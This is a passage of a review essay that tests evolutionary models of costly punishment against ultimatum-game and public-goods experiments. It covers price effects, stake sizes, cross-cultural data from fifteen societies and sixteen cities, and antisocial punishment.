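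Commitment cannot benefit a responder in an anonymous laboratory game, so people must bring the disposition with them. This is easier to defend than the idea that they mistake the game for a repeated one. A responder who refused only when it benefited her would not be committed, and a proposer who knew this could safely offer her less whenever refusing would not benefit her. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders only partly fit this explanation, since they demanded less when proposers could not see their past decisions.

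In the companion paper *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen compare commitment with the idea that a general dislike of inequality evolved in other situations and carries over to this game. They object that models of those other situations mostly produce altruism or perhaps spite, not a dislike of inequality. They also cite experiments by Sally Blount and by Armin Falk and colleagues, in which rejections depended on whether a person or a computer had chosen the offer, and on what else the proposer could have offered. Someone who only disliked unequal outcomes would ignore both factors, but a committed responder would not, because the threat of rejection can only influence a proposer who has a choice.

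### Revenge among few rivals

Refusing can also benefit a responder who competes with the proposer. In 1999, Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler modelled the evolution of preferences instead of behaviour. Their players choose rationally given their preferences, and selection then changes those preferences according to how much the players earn. According to *Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection*, the result is that people who enjoy lowering others' payoffs can spread if the harm they do is large enough relative to their own loss.

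How large is enough follows from the condition for relative payoffs, that the efficiency of punishment must exceed the number of competitors. Rejecting an offer of *m* has an efficiency of (100 − *m*)/*m*, so in a population of *N* people the responder gains on her rivals when

*m* < 100/*N*.

In a population of four, a responder should refuse any offer below 25, and in one of ten, any offer below 10. Nowak and colleagues cite the same limit as a reason to doubt this explanation, since in a population of 100 it would justify refusing only offers below 1. The explanation can account for refusals of 20 only if people competed with no more than three others, and for refusals of 30 only if they competed with no more than two. Hetzer and Sornette's simulations make a similar assumption by using isolated groups of four.

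Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, let preferences evolve among players who face both ultimatum games and dictator games and must have the same preferences in both. The players evolved a strong wish to repay good with good and bad with bad, but little concern for equality as such. This again fits the evidence that responders care about what the proposer could have done.

Competition between groups, by contrast, explains punishment in public goods games better than it explains rejection. Rand and colleagues point out that a group whose members all make and accept tiny offers earns as much on average as one whose members all share equally. The players divide 100 units in either case, whereas every rejection destroys all 100. In public goods games, punishment can raise contributions to a common project, but the ultimatum game has no such project.

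### Testing the models on minimum acceptable offers

Many of these models can match the average offer or the average minimum with suitable settings, so Akdeniz and van Veelen compare the whole distribution of minimums. If refusing an offer can only cost money, a lower minimum is always at least as good as a higher one. Errors and mutations may keep high minimums in the population, but zero should be the most common minimum, and each higher value should be less common than the one before.

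They pooled eight experiments, with 2,545 participants, in which responders had stated in advance what they would accept. Zero was far from the most common minimum, and more people had minimums between 25 and 50 than below 25. Rounding is unlikely to explain this, because each range contains three multiples of ten. The larger sample is an advance, because Rand and colleagues had noted that the few distributions they knew of disagreed, with one having a single peak and another having peaks at 0 and 50.

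Akdeniz and van Veelen also tested whether selfish people who make mistakes could produce the rejections seen in experiments. They assumed that a responder is more likely to choose the more profitable option when more money is at stake. She would accept an offer of zero half the time, since both choices leave her with nothing, and accept any positive offer more than half the time. In 1,496 decisions about actual offers, responders did not behave like this. The fitted curve gives the following rejection rates.

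| Offer | Rejection rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 39% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 40 | 12% |

Responders rejected offers below about 14 more often than they accepted them. Carelessness cannot fully explain this, so they must have had some reason to prefer getting nothing.

The two data sets partly disagree. On the fitted curve, about 70% of responders accept an offer of 25, which suggests that most minimums are below 25. But among participants who stated a minimum in advance, more chose one above 25 than below. The participants came from different experiments, but people may also be tougher when they state a rule than when they have money in front of them. The finding that high minimums outnumber low ones may therefore depend on the method. It is safer to conclude that lower minimums are not always more common than higher ones. If they were, the fitted curve should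 be steepest at zero, but it is steepest at an offer of about 14.

*Evolution and the ultimatum game*, in the version published in 2023, concludes that the data contradict the models of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues, along with any other model in which rejecting has no benefit. The claim about all such models is slightly too broad. In Sánchez and Cuesta's main model, no agent gains by refusing, but selection favours higher minimums because they come with higher offers, so the most common minimum is well above zero. That model fails instead because its agents' minimums at any one time cover only about a tenth of the possible range, far less than people's do. Huck and Oechssler's limit has a similar problem, since it gives everyone in a population of the same size the same minimum.

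The data do not contradict commitment, but this is weaker than support, because Akdeniz and van Veelen did not fit their commitment model's predicted distribution to the observed one. Their case for commitment rests partly on its wider scope, since it might explain not only rejection but also why people contribute to public goods and return money in trust games. Mistakes that harm one side more than the other cannot explain why people return money in trust games, or why they contribute to public goods, where all players are in the same position.

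The same test applies to Darcet and Sornette's formula. If each responder has a fixed minimum, *k*(100 − 2*m*)/*m* is the share of responders who demand more than *m*. With a *k* of 0.2, nobody would demand less than 14, yet on the fitted curve 43% of responders accept an offer of 10. No other value of *k* fits the whole curve either, because *k* would have to be 0.25 to match the rejection rate at an offer of 40, but only 0.07 at an offer of 10.

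## Do people punish as the models say when its price changes?

Darcet and Sornette calculated a coefficient of 0.2 for the public goods game, which matches experiments in which each unit spent on punishment removed about 3 units from the target. Several other rules give the same number at that efficiency but different numbers at others, so experiments that vary the efficiency can help tell them apart.

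### What each rule predicts

The price of punishment is what a punisher pays to do one unit of damage, or 1/*r*. The table gives the predictions for the four-person game with a multiplier of 1.6. All amounts are per unit of shortfall, which is how much less the target gave than the punisher.

| Efficiency (*r*) | Price of one unit of damage | Spending, Darcet and Sornette | Damage, Darcet and Sornette | Damage if each punisher cancels the target's gain | Damage if spending stays at 0.2 |
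|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under Darcet and Sornette's formula, people should inflict less damage as damage becomes cheaper, the reverse of an ordinary demand curve. For the average member to break even by contributing one more unit, damage has to exceed spending by 0.4 per unit of shortfall, as it does in every row of the table. When punishment is expensive, her own spending on it cancels more of what she saves by contributing, so the others have to threaten her with more damage. At a price of *p*, the damage is 0.4/(1 − *p*), which grows without limit as the price approaches 1. Above that price, no coefficient lets her break even.

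In Hetzer and Sornette's version with relative payoffs, damage has to exceed spending by 0.5 instead of 0.4, so damage also falls as punishment becomes cheaper. The formula for the third-party game, *k* = 1/(2*r*), implies that damage is half the payoff gap at every price. Damage doesn't depend on price in the public goods game either, if each punisher cancels what the target gained.

Some papers testing these predictions use "punishment" for what the punisher spends, and others use it for the damage she inflicts. The two can move in opposite directions. If the price doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 per unit of damage and a punisher reduces the damage from 4 units to 3, her spending rises from 1 unit to 1.5. Total damage also depends on how much free-riding there is to punish. The formulas give damage per unit of shortfall, so a fall in total damage does not confirm them if it happened because group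 members contributed more.

### Four efficiencies in the same game

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, used almost exactly the game the table was calculated for. They had 120 participants in London play ten rounds in fixed groups. Six groups played without punishment, and six played at each efficiency from 1 to 4. Members received new identification numbers every round, so nobody could track who had done what. The table shows total spending and damage for the 24 people in each condition.

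| Efficiency | Average contribution | Total spent on punishing | Total damage | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | – | – | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 300 | 300 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 256 | 512 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 202 | 606 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 102 | 408 | 28.1 |

Spending on punishment was 60% lower at an efficiency of 4 than at 2, close to the two-thirds fall that Darcet and Sornette's formula predicts. But the match is misleading, because people also contributed more at an efficiency of 4, which gave them less reason to punish one another. Total damage was 18% higher at an efficiency of 3 than at 2, even though people contributed more and the formula predicts that damage per unit of shortfall falls by a quarter.

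Nikiforakis and Normann also estimated the damage one member inflicts on another while holding constant how far the target fell below the average of the others. Damage rose by about 0.5 units from an efficiency of 1 to 2 and by 0.2 from 2 to 3, then fell by 0.1 from 3 to 4. By Darcet and Sornette's formula, a member who gave 5 units more than the target should inflict 4 units of damage at an efficiency of 2, 3 units at 3 and 2.7 at 4. The observed damage changed so little from 2 to 4 that it is closer to constant than to this predicted fall. However, Nikiforakis and Normann estimated one effect of efficiency for all shortfalls, whereas in the formula efficiency changes how steeply punishment rises with the shortfall. Their estimate is therefore a better test of the prediction's direction than of its size.

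Contributions provide a second check. If people adjusted *k* as the formula requires, the average member would have no reason to change her contribution at any efficiency above 1. If *k* instead stayed at 0.2, contributions should fall at efficiencies of 1 and 2, hold steady at 3 and rise at 4. In the experiment they fell at 1, showed no significant trend at 2, and rose at 3 and 4. A fixed *k* matches these results more closely than an adjusted one, though any theory in which people respond to fines would predict the same ordering of the four conditions.

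Because groups stayed together, some participants may have punished to raise their later earnings, which would be more profitable at a high efficiency. In the last round, when punishing could no longer do this, 9 of 24 participants still punished at an efficiency of 4, compared with 5 at an efficiency of 3, 3 at 2 and 2 at 1. More people punished where it was cheaper, even though there were fewer free riders to punish.

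In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied the cost to the punisher and the impact on the target separately, using an unusually large number of participants. Punishment depended strongly on the ratio of the two, which supports the models' use of a single number, *r*. But cooperation survived only when the cost was low and the impact high. The effect of punishment on cooperation depended only on how much free-riding went unpunished. The linear rule punishes even the smallest shortfall, so it has no threshold below which free-riding goes unpunished.

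Punishment affected earnings differently in the two experiments. In Egas and Riedl's, participants earned least where punishment maintained cooperation, because punishment reduced earnings by more than the extra contributions raised them. In Nikiforakis and Normann's, participants earned most at the highest efficiency, but groups needed time to recover their early losses. At an efficiency of 3, their total earnings exceeded those of groups without punishment only from the seventh round on. Egas and Riedl doubt that altruistic punishment alone could maintain cooperation, even if selection also acts on groups.

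### Prices drawn at random

In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) had 216 students play five rounds in groups of three. No two students met twice, so no one could benefit later from punishing. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per round, and each dollar contributed returned 0.60 to every group member. After contributing, students learned what the others had given and their own price for removing one dollar from another member. This price changed from round to round, ranging from 0 to 1.20 dollars in one version, from 0 to 0.30 in another, and from 0.30 to 0.70 in a third.

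With three members and a return of 0.60, Darcet and Sornette's formula again gives damage of 0.4/(1 − *p*) per unit of shortfall. The table compares this with the average damage that students, including those who did not punish, inflicted on each of the other members. Both should change in the same direction, but their levels are not comparable because the observed figures are not per unit of shortfall.

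| Price | Average damage inflicted | Average spending | Predicted damage per unit of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 3 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.46 | none |

As the price rose from 0.05 to 0.60, damage fell by three quarters, while the formula predicts that it should more than double. Spending rose, as predicted, but only threefold instead of nearly thirtyfold. Someone who looked only at spending might therefore think the formula was wrong only about the size of the change.

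Some of these prices come from different versions of the experiment, but the result also holds when Anderson and Putterman control for the target's shortfall. For a target who gave 2 dollars less than the average of the others, raising the price from 0.40 to 0.90 halves the expected damage, from 0.40 dollars to 0.20, whereas the formula predicts that the damage should rise sixfold.

The predicted level of punishment is also too high near an efficiency of 3. At a price of 0.30, increasing the shortfall from 2 to 4 dollars raises the expected damage from 0.43 to 0.73, or by 0.15 per dollar, whereas the formula predicts 0.57 per dollar. The formula matched Fehr and Gächter's experiments, but it failed in this game, where it should have worked just as well.

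Darcet and Sornette have one good objection to this test. Students contributed without knowing anyone's price, so their contributions could respond only to the punishment they expected on average. A population can provide a given average deterrent most cheaply by punishing heavily when the price is low and lightly when it is high. Each individual can therefore punish less at higher prices while the population still deters efficiently.

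Comparing the versions avoids this objection, because students knew the range of prices when they contributed. The average price was 0.13 in the cheapest version and 0.50 in the version without any low prices. Average damage was only a fifth as high in the second, at 0.38 dollars per other member compared with 1.88, although by the formula it should have been higher. Spending was almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.14. Contributions were slightly higher where punishment was cheap, at 6.8 dollars compared with 6.3, but students earned less there because they destroyed more than the extra contributions were worth.

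Cost does not fully explain how people punish. When punishing was free, students still aimed mainly at low contributors, although a purely selfish person would have had no reason to choose one target over another. At a price of 1.20, 14 of 72 students still punished, paying more than their targets lost. Someone who wanted only to get ahead of her group would not have punished at that price, because in a group of three punishing improves one's relative position only at prices below 0.50.

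Anderson and Putterman also sorted students statistically into three types. About 31% hardly ever punished, and 47% responded to both free-riding and price. The other 22% punished heavily and, unless punishment was free, paid little attention to what the target had contributed. Both groups of punishers punished less when the price was higher.

### Who responds to price

*The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006) studied 72 students in groups of four that re-formed in each of 15 rounds. Every student could see and punish only one other member, who could not see or punish the student in return. Students therefore could not leave the punishing to others and did not have to guess how much others would punish the same person. The price was 0.25, 0.50, 1, 2 or 4 units per unit of damage, and it changed every three rounds. Half the sessions began with the lowest price and half with the highest.

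The formula must change because each person has only one possible punisher and one possible target. Contributing one unit costs 0.5 at Carpenter's per-capita return of 0.5, and the average member breaks even when *k* is 1/(*r* − 1). Damage per unit of shortfall should therefore be 1.33 at a price of 0.25 and 2 at a price of 0.50. At the three higher prices, no coefficient lets the average member break even.

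Carpenter reports the price elasticity of damage, the percentage by which damage changes when the price rises by 1%. An elasticity of zero means constant damage, and −1 means constant spending. His first estimate was −1.22, but it was −0.79 after he controlled for several factors, including how much the punisher and the target had contributed. Both estimates imply that people inflict less damage when it costs more, whereas Darcet and Sornette's formula requires a positive elasticity. For each 1% rise in price, spending falls by about 0.2% under the first estimate and rises by about 0.2% under the second. In the sessions where the price rose, students had stopped punishing by the time it reached 4.

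Most of the response to price came from free riders. Carpenter divided students by how much they contributed and whom they punished. Free riders who punished other free riders made up 32% of the sample and had a price elasticity of −1.03. Contributors who punished free riders made up 31% and had an elasticity of −0.34. The contributors' response to price was not statistically significant, so their behaviour is compatible with inflicting the same damage at every price.

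This is the best evidence in these experiments for a rule that cancels the target's gain, and it comes from the people who best fit the description of altruistic punishers. But it is based on about 300 decisions, which may be too few to detect a moderate response to price. Anderson and Putterman's students who punished in proportion to free-riding clearly responded to price. Carpenter believes that these contributors follow a norm that requires them to punish, whatever the effect. Being punished did not lead people to contribute more in the next round, but punishers kept punishing.

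### Group size and the return on contributions

Darcet and Sornette's formula also predicts that, at a fixed per-capita return, *k* falls as the number of possible punishers rises, so the total punishment a free rider faces stays the same. According to Carpenter, an experiment he ran with Bowles and Gintis found that free riders received more punishment in larger groups and when the return was higher. The formula predicts no change with group size and less punishment at a higher return, because a higher return makes contributing less costly and so easier to enforce.

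The relative-payoff version does slightly better, predicting somewhat more punishment in larger groups and no change with the return. If each punisher has a fixed *k*, total punishment should rise in proportion to the number of punishers. The effect of the return would make sense if people punish in proportion to the harm they suffer. But these comparisons use total punishment, which may also reflect differences in how much free riders held back.

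A later study by Carpenter varied how many group members each person could punish. Contributions were high regardless of group size when everyone could punish everyone else, but they collapsed about as quickly as they did without punishment when each person could punish only one other member. By the formula, a lone punisher in a group of four should spend three times as much per unit of shortfall as each of three punishers would, because nobody else adds to the threat. If people had done so, contributions should have held up. They probably did not adjust enough to being the only punisher, which also counts against the rule that each punisher cancels the target's gain by herself.

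### A price that rises with the offence

In these laboratory games, a unit of damage costs a participant the same whether the target withheld a little or a lot. Outside the laboratory, a serious offender may be more dangerous to confront. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how people reacted to violations in everyday life. They found that people worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious, so the price of direct punishment rises with severity.

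By Darcet and Sornette's formula, punishment would then rise more than proportionately with the severity of the violation, because the violation is greater and damage costs the punisher more. Balafoutas and colleagues found instead that punishment did not increase with severity at all. Among people who confront a violator, the higher price could cancel out their greater anger, which would be an ordinary response to price. This explanation is less convincing for people who punish by withholding help, because they risk less retaliation and still did not punish serious violations more. The result is therefore a problem for the linear rule itself as well as for how the models calculate its slope.

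### Larger sums in the ultimatum game

A responder who refuses a fifth of the money gives up $2 if the total is $10 and $200 if it is $1,000. Darcet and Sornette's formula predicts the same rejection rate in both cases, as long as proposers offer the same shares.

Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India with very large sums, the largest a thousand times the smallest. They encouraged proposers to make low offers, because otherwise few responders would have faced one. Responders were less likely to reject the same share of a larger sum, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost nothing.

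This differs from a higher price per unit of damage, since the proposer's loss grows along with the responder's. It shows that people also care about the absolute amount they give up. A responder's wish to hurt an unfair proposer need not grow in proportion to the money. The lower rejection rates among the Indian students in Boarini and colleagues' experiment, for whom a dollar bought more, also suggest that the absolute amount matters.

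Models in which refusing gives a responder a reputation for toughness do no better at explaining the result by themselves, because refusing remains exactly as worthwhile as before if all offers and future gains grow in the same proportion. They could explain it if a single game has unusually high stakes and the reputation brings better offers only in games with ordinary stakes. The model by Gale and colleagues also fits the result, since it assumes that responders make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

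### Could contributions have adjusted instead?

In Darcet and Sornette's simulation, *k* fell less than their formula predicts when punishment was very efficient, because contributions changed instead. They could argue that the same happens in experiments. If *k* stays at 0.2 in the four-person game, a member does best to contribute an amount that a third of the others do not exceed when efficiency is 2, half when it is 3 and 60% when it is 4. Spending would then stay constant while damage rises as its price falls, giving an elasticity of −1, which is between Carpenter's two estimates.

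The argument predicts the right direction of change, but it also implies that the rules of the game no longer determine *k*. Darcet and Sornette obtained a *k* of 0.2 by setting the share to one half, and if the share can take other values, so can *k*. Their simulation does not support the argument over the range of efficiencies that Nikiforakis and Normann used, because the share began to rise only at higher efficiencies. The argument also cannot explain why Anderson and Putterman's students reacted to their own price, which they learned only after everyone had contributed.

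### An inherited coefficient

Another possible defence is that punishment evolved to suit past conditions, so we shouldn't expect it to track prices set by an experimenter. Hetzer and Sornette describe *k* as a shared norm on which people converged over hundreds of thousands of years, and such a norm would hardly change during an hour in a laboratory.

The defence that *k* is inherited protects the theory from the price experiments, but it gives up the theory's best quantitative evidence, the match with Fehr and Gächter's data. Hetzer and Sornette calculated *k* from the laboratory's own group size and efficiency, and Darcet and Sornette also used the laboratory's multiplier. If *k* is inherited, the calculation should instead use the values that prevailed when it evolved, which nobody knows. Many combinations would give 0.2. A group of seven with a per-capita return of 0.4 and an efficiency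 of 2 gives it, as does a group of four with an efficiency of 3. The match would then be a coincidence, unless the payoffs Fehr and Gächter chose happened to resemble those of the ancestral past.

An inherited coefficient could account for punishers who ignore the price, but it also fails to explain why most punishers responded to the price by reducing damage when the formula required more. Learned habits of punishing may change quickly too. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes an experiment in which successive generations of participants played and later generations received advice. When punishing was free, many participants punished in every generation that received advice. When it cost 1 cent, punishing disappeared by the fourth generation in one series, then recovered and stabilised.

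Egas and Riedl suggest that people punish partly from emotion and partly by weighing cost against impact. This is a more modest cost-benefit explanation, in which anger creates the wish to punish and the price affects how far people act on it. Selection could well have produced such a tendency, since punishment that does more damage per unit spent also deters more and improves the punisher's relative position more. This explains why people inflict more damage when it is cheap, but it gives no value for *k* at an efficiency of 3 or any other.

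## Do the predictions hold across societies?

If punishment evolved together with local norms about how much to offer, as Darcet and Sornette suggest, responders in the ultimatum game should be more lenient in societies where offers are lower. Their formulas for the third-party and public goods games depend only on the rules, so people playing the same game should punish at the same rate in every society, unless societies disagree about what is fair. The comparison of French and Indian students was a poor test of the link between offers and leniency, because the two groups' average offers to compatriots were almost the same.

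### Offers and rejections in fifteen populations

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities in Colombia, wage workers in Ghana, and students and other adults in the United States. The games were anonymous and one-off, with a day's local wage at stake. Responders stated in advance which offers they would accept, from zero to the full sum in steps of a tenth.

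In every population, fewer responders refused as offers rose from nothing to an even split, but refusal rates varied widely. Fewer than 15% of responders refused an offer of 10 units out of 100 among the Tsimane, Shuar, Yasawa and Samburu and in the Tanzanian village of Isanga, while more than 60% refused it in four other populations. Differences between population averages accounted for 34% of the variation in minimum acceptable offers. When Henrich and colleagues left the populations out of the analysis, sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth explained only 16% of the variation, so these measures cannot account for most of the differences.

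*Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) lists average results from the same project. The table shows eight of the populations, with all amounts out of 100. The last column gives the smallest transfer that observers in the third-party game left unpunished.

| Population | Ultimatum offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Dictator gift | Smallest unpunished transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
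| Hadza (Tanzania) | 26 | 25 | 26 | 9 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 27 | 7 | 26 | 4 |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 35 | 6 | 40 | 22 |
| Gusii (Kenya) | 40 | 38 | 33 | 41 |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 40 | 6 | 35 | 7 |
| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 48 | 12 | 47 | 25 |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 51 | 37 | 41 | 10 |

Proposers did not offer less in societies where responders would accept less. Gusii and Yasawa proposers both offered 40 on average, but Gusii responders demanded at least 38 and Yasawa responders only 6. Across all 15 samples, the correlation between average offers and average minimums is about 0.16. With so few populations, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

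Darcet and Sornette's formula fails most clearly where responders are lenient. If all proposers offered 35, *k* would be 0.16, and it would be higher if offers varied around that average. The linear rule then predicts that a responder offered 10 will spend about 13 units to punish. Refusing costs the responder only 10, so almost everyone should refuse. Proposers in the Samburu, Yasawa, Shuar and Isanga samples offered 35 or more on average, yet fewer than 15% of responders in each refused 10.

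The formula also assumes that the average proposer could not earn more by offering less. A Yasawa proposer who offered 10 could expect to earn more than 76 units, while one who offered 40 could keep at most 60. In eight of the 15 populations, an offer of 10 would have earned proposers the most. Maragoli proposers, by contrast, offered too little, averaging 25 when responders demanded 30.

Fear of rejection may influence offers less in poorer countries. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, compares what people give in 96 ultimatum game results, where the other player can refuse the offer, with what they give in 144 dictator game results, where the other player cannot. The less developed the country, the harder it is to detect a difference between the two. If people offer a customary share regardless of what responders will accept, researchers cannot calculate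 rejection rates from offers.

### Third parties in the same populations

In the third-party game, the observer had 50 units and could pay 10 to take 30 from the allocator. This gives the usual efficiency of 3, but observers could not choose how much to spend. By Darcet and Sornette's calculation, the average damage should equal the amount by which the transfer falls short of 50. All observers should therefore punish transfers of 20 or less, two thirds should punish a transfer of 30, and one third should punish a transfer of 40. The smallest transfer that an observer leaves unpunished should then average 40.

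The Gusii and the Maragoli match this almost exactly, with averages of 41 and 40. But the average was 22 across all participants and 4 among the Tsimane. When the allocator gave nothing, two thirds of all observers punished, but the share ranged from about 28% among the Hadza and Tsimane to more than 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli. A formula based only on the rules of the game cannot explain this range. However, the game is an imperfect test of deterrence, because an allocator who gave nothing would keep 70 units even if every observer punished.

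Tsimane dictators gave 26 on average with no threat of punishment, so the Tsimane evidently don't regard a transfer of 5 as a normal share. If they thought 5 was fair, they would have little to punish, and differing views of the fair split could reconcile the formula with their behavior.

Henrich and colleagues found that people gave more in the dictator game in societies where observers punished more. Where the smallest unpunished transfer was 10 units higher, dictators gave about 2 to 3 units more, depending on how the researchers weighted the samples and adjusted for differences between continents. They see this as a sign that punishment and generosity evolved together, since societies where people punish unfairness can sustain stronger norms of sharing.

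The relationship between punishment and generosity depends heavily on two populations. Barr and colleagues list average punishment and average giving for 13 samples, which include the American students but not the other American adults. The correlation between the two averages is about 0.35, but it disappears without the Hadza and the Tsimane, who gave little and rarely punished. The data are compatible with punishment and generosity evolving together, but are weak evidence for it.

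### Refusing too much

In six of the 14 non-student populations, responders also refused offers above an even split, and did so more often as the offers increased. In two of these populations, about half or more refused an offer of the entire sum. Henrich and colleagues doubt that these people misunderstood the game, because every participant had to answer test questions correctly before playing. Other researchers have found similar refusals in Russia and China.

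Darcet and Sornette's rule cannot produce these refusals, because it sets punishment to zero once the other person has given at least half. Extending the rule to generous offers would not benefit the responder. If she refuses 80 units out of 100, she loses 80 and the proposer loses only 20, an efficiency of 0.25, so her relative position gets worse. A reputation for refusing such offers would lead proposers to offer her less.

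A dislike of inequality can explain refusals at both ends. In Barr and colleagues' model, a player's utility is her own share minus α times the variance of everyone's shares, where α measures how much she dislikes inequality. If she accepts a share *m* of the total, her utility is

*m* − α(1 − 2*m*)²/4.

If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. A responder with an α of 5 refuses offers of 20 or less, accepts offers from 30 to 90, and refuses 100. As a dictator, she would give away a share of 1/2 − 1/(2α), which is 40 units. In the model, then, people who refuse very generous offers also give generously, and Barr and colleagues found most such refusals in societies where dictators gave more.

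The model does not explain all the differences between populations. Gusii and Yasawa dictators gave 33 and 35 on average, which corresponds to an α of about 3. People with that α should refuse 20 and accept 30, but on average Gusii responders demanded more and Yasawa responders far less. Barr and colleagues conclude that aversion to inequality was the main motive in these games, but that uncertainty and a desire for revenge may also have affected how people punished.

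### Punishing contributors in sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-person public goods game. They used the same payoffs from which Darcet and Sornette calculated a *k* of 0.2. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The students were similar in age and usually middle class, so differences in wealth and education should matter less than in the villages.

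Punishment of free riders varied surprisingly little between cities, and the differences were not quite statistically significant. In Boston, students spent an average of 0.96 units to punish someone who had given 1 to 10 units less than they had, and 2.74 units when the shortfall was 11 to 20. If the shortfalls averaged the midpoint of each range, *k* was about 0.17 for small shortfalls and 0.18 for large ones. These values are similar enough to be good evidence for the linear rule in Boston, and both are close to the predicted 0.2. However, because the groups were fixed, students also had a selfish reason to punish.

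The cities differed strongly in *antisocial punishment*, meaning punishment of people who gave at least as much as the punisher. The table lists eight of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
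| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Across cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions when punishment was allowed was −0.90. Between groups in the same city, one extra point of average punishment of free riders went with contributions about 0.5 units higher, and one extra point of antisocial punishment went with contributions about 1.3 units lower.

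Free riders also responded less to punishment where antisocial punishment was common. They may have seen little reason to contribute more if people would punish them anyway, or they may have felt less ashamed. Students seem to have brought some of these expectations to the experiment, because first-round contributions, made before anyone had experienced punishment, were already lower in cities where antisocial punishment was later heavier.

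In Darcet and Sornette's framework, contributions should fall if people punish each extra unit of generosity as heavily as each unit of shortfall. But contributions held steady or rose in every city when punishment was allowed. One likely reason is that antisocial punishment did not grow with generosity. In most cities, students spent less on punishing someone the more that person had contributed, so a single coefficient for how much someone's contribution exceeded the punisher's would misdescribe their behavior.

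Revenge explains part of this behaviour. In about half the cities, students who were punished more in one round clearly punished more antisocially in the next. But Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that antisocial punishment also occurred in the first round, when nobody had anything to avenge. Sometimes the lowest contributor punished the second-lowest, apparently to make that player contribute more while continuing to free-ride.

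Herrmann and colleagues also compared punishment with national surveys of attitudes to tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. In countries where people condemned these things more strongly, students punished free riders more and high contributors less. They also punished high contributors less in countries with a stronger rule of law. These links suggest that local norms affect whom people punish, though Bryson and colleagues note that punishment could instead affect the norms, or that both could have a common cause. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary in which Herbert Gintis connected low antisocial punishment with democracy. China is a clear exception, because students in Chengdu rarely punished high contributors.

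### What happens when models allow it

The simulations by Darcet and Sornette and by Hetzer and Sornette rule out antisocial punishment by assumption, so they cannot explain why it was common in Muscat and rare in Boston.

Models without this restriction differ on whether antisocial punishment can evolve. Selection favoured it in Rand and Nowak's model, but Bryson and colleagues describe simulations in which it did not evolve unless punishing itself brought a net benefit. Agents in these simulations played a public goods game in groups that lasted for several generations and then mixed. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, so productive groups supplied more of the next population. An agent who punished a contributor lowered her own payoff, while the other group members gained just as much relative to the victim without punishing.

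Bryson and colleagues propose that the missing benefit is social status, which people gain through aggression against either free riders or contributors. If so, people should punish contributors more where their own welfare depends on their rank within the group, and less where it depends on the group's success. This could explain why cities differ. But the researchers inferred the benefit because their model failed without it, and did not measure any gain in status, so the explanation still needs an independent test.

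Punishing contributors may also persist because, with the payoffs in this experiment, it costs the punisher nothing in relative terms. But this was true in all 16 cities, so it can explain why antisocial punishment is possible but not why it is common in some places and rare in others.

### How much of the difference between studies is geographical?

Experiments in single cities can exaggerate cultural differences, because two cities in one country may differ as much as two countries. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) therefore combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejection rates varied far more between studies than average offers did.

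Much of this variation came from the experiments themselves. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to decide in advance which offers they would accept. They were lower when more money was at stake or the offered share was larger. Together with the year of publication and participants' experience and field of study, these factors explained 34% of the variation. Adding eight regions, such as western Europe, Africa and the western United States, raised this to 48%.

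The 14 points are a generous estimate of the difference geography makes, because comparing eight regions requires seven variables, and adding even seven irrelevant variables to a sample of 66 studies would raise the explained share by about 8 points on average. But the regions are so broad that they hide differences between the countries within them. The 14 points also cannot be compared with the 34% that Henrich and colleagues found, which refers to differences between individuals' minimums rather than between study results.

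With the offered share and the other factors held constant, the rejection rate was 13 points higher in Asia than in the eastern United States, though this difference was only weakly significant. The rate was 7 points lower in the western United States than in the eastern part, so regional differences are not always differences in national culture. Offers did not differ significantly between regions. If *k* had evolved together with offers, regions with different rejection rates should also have had different offers.

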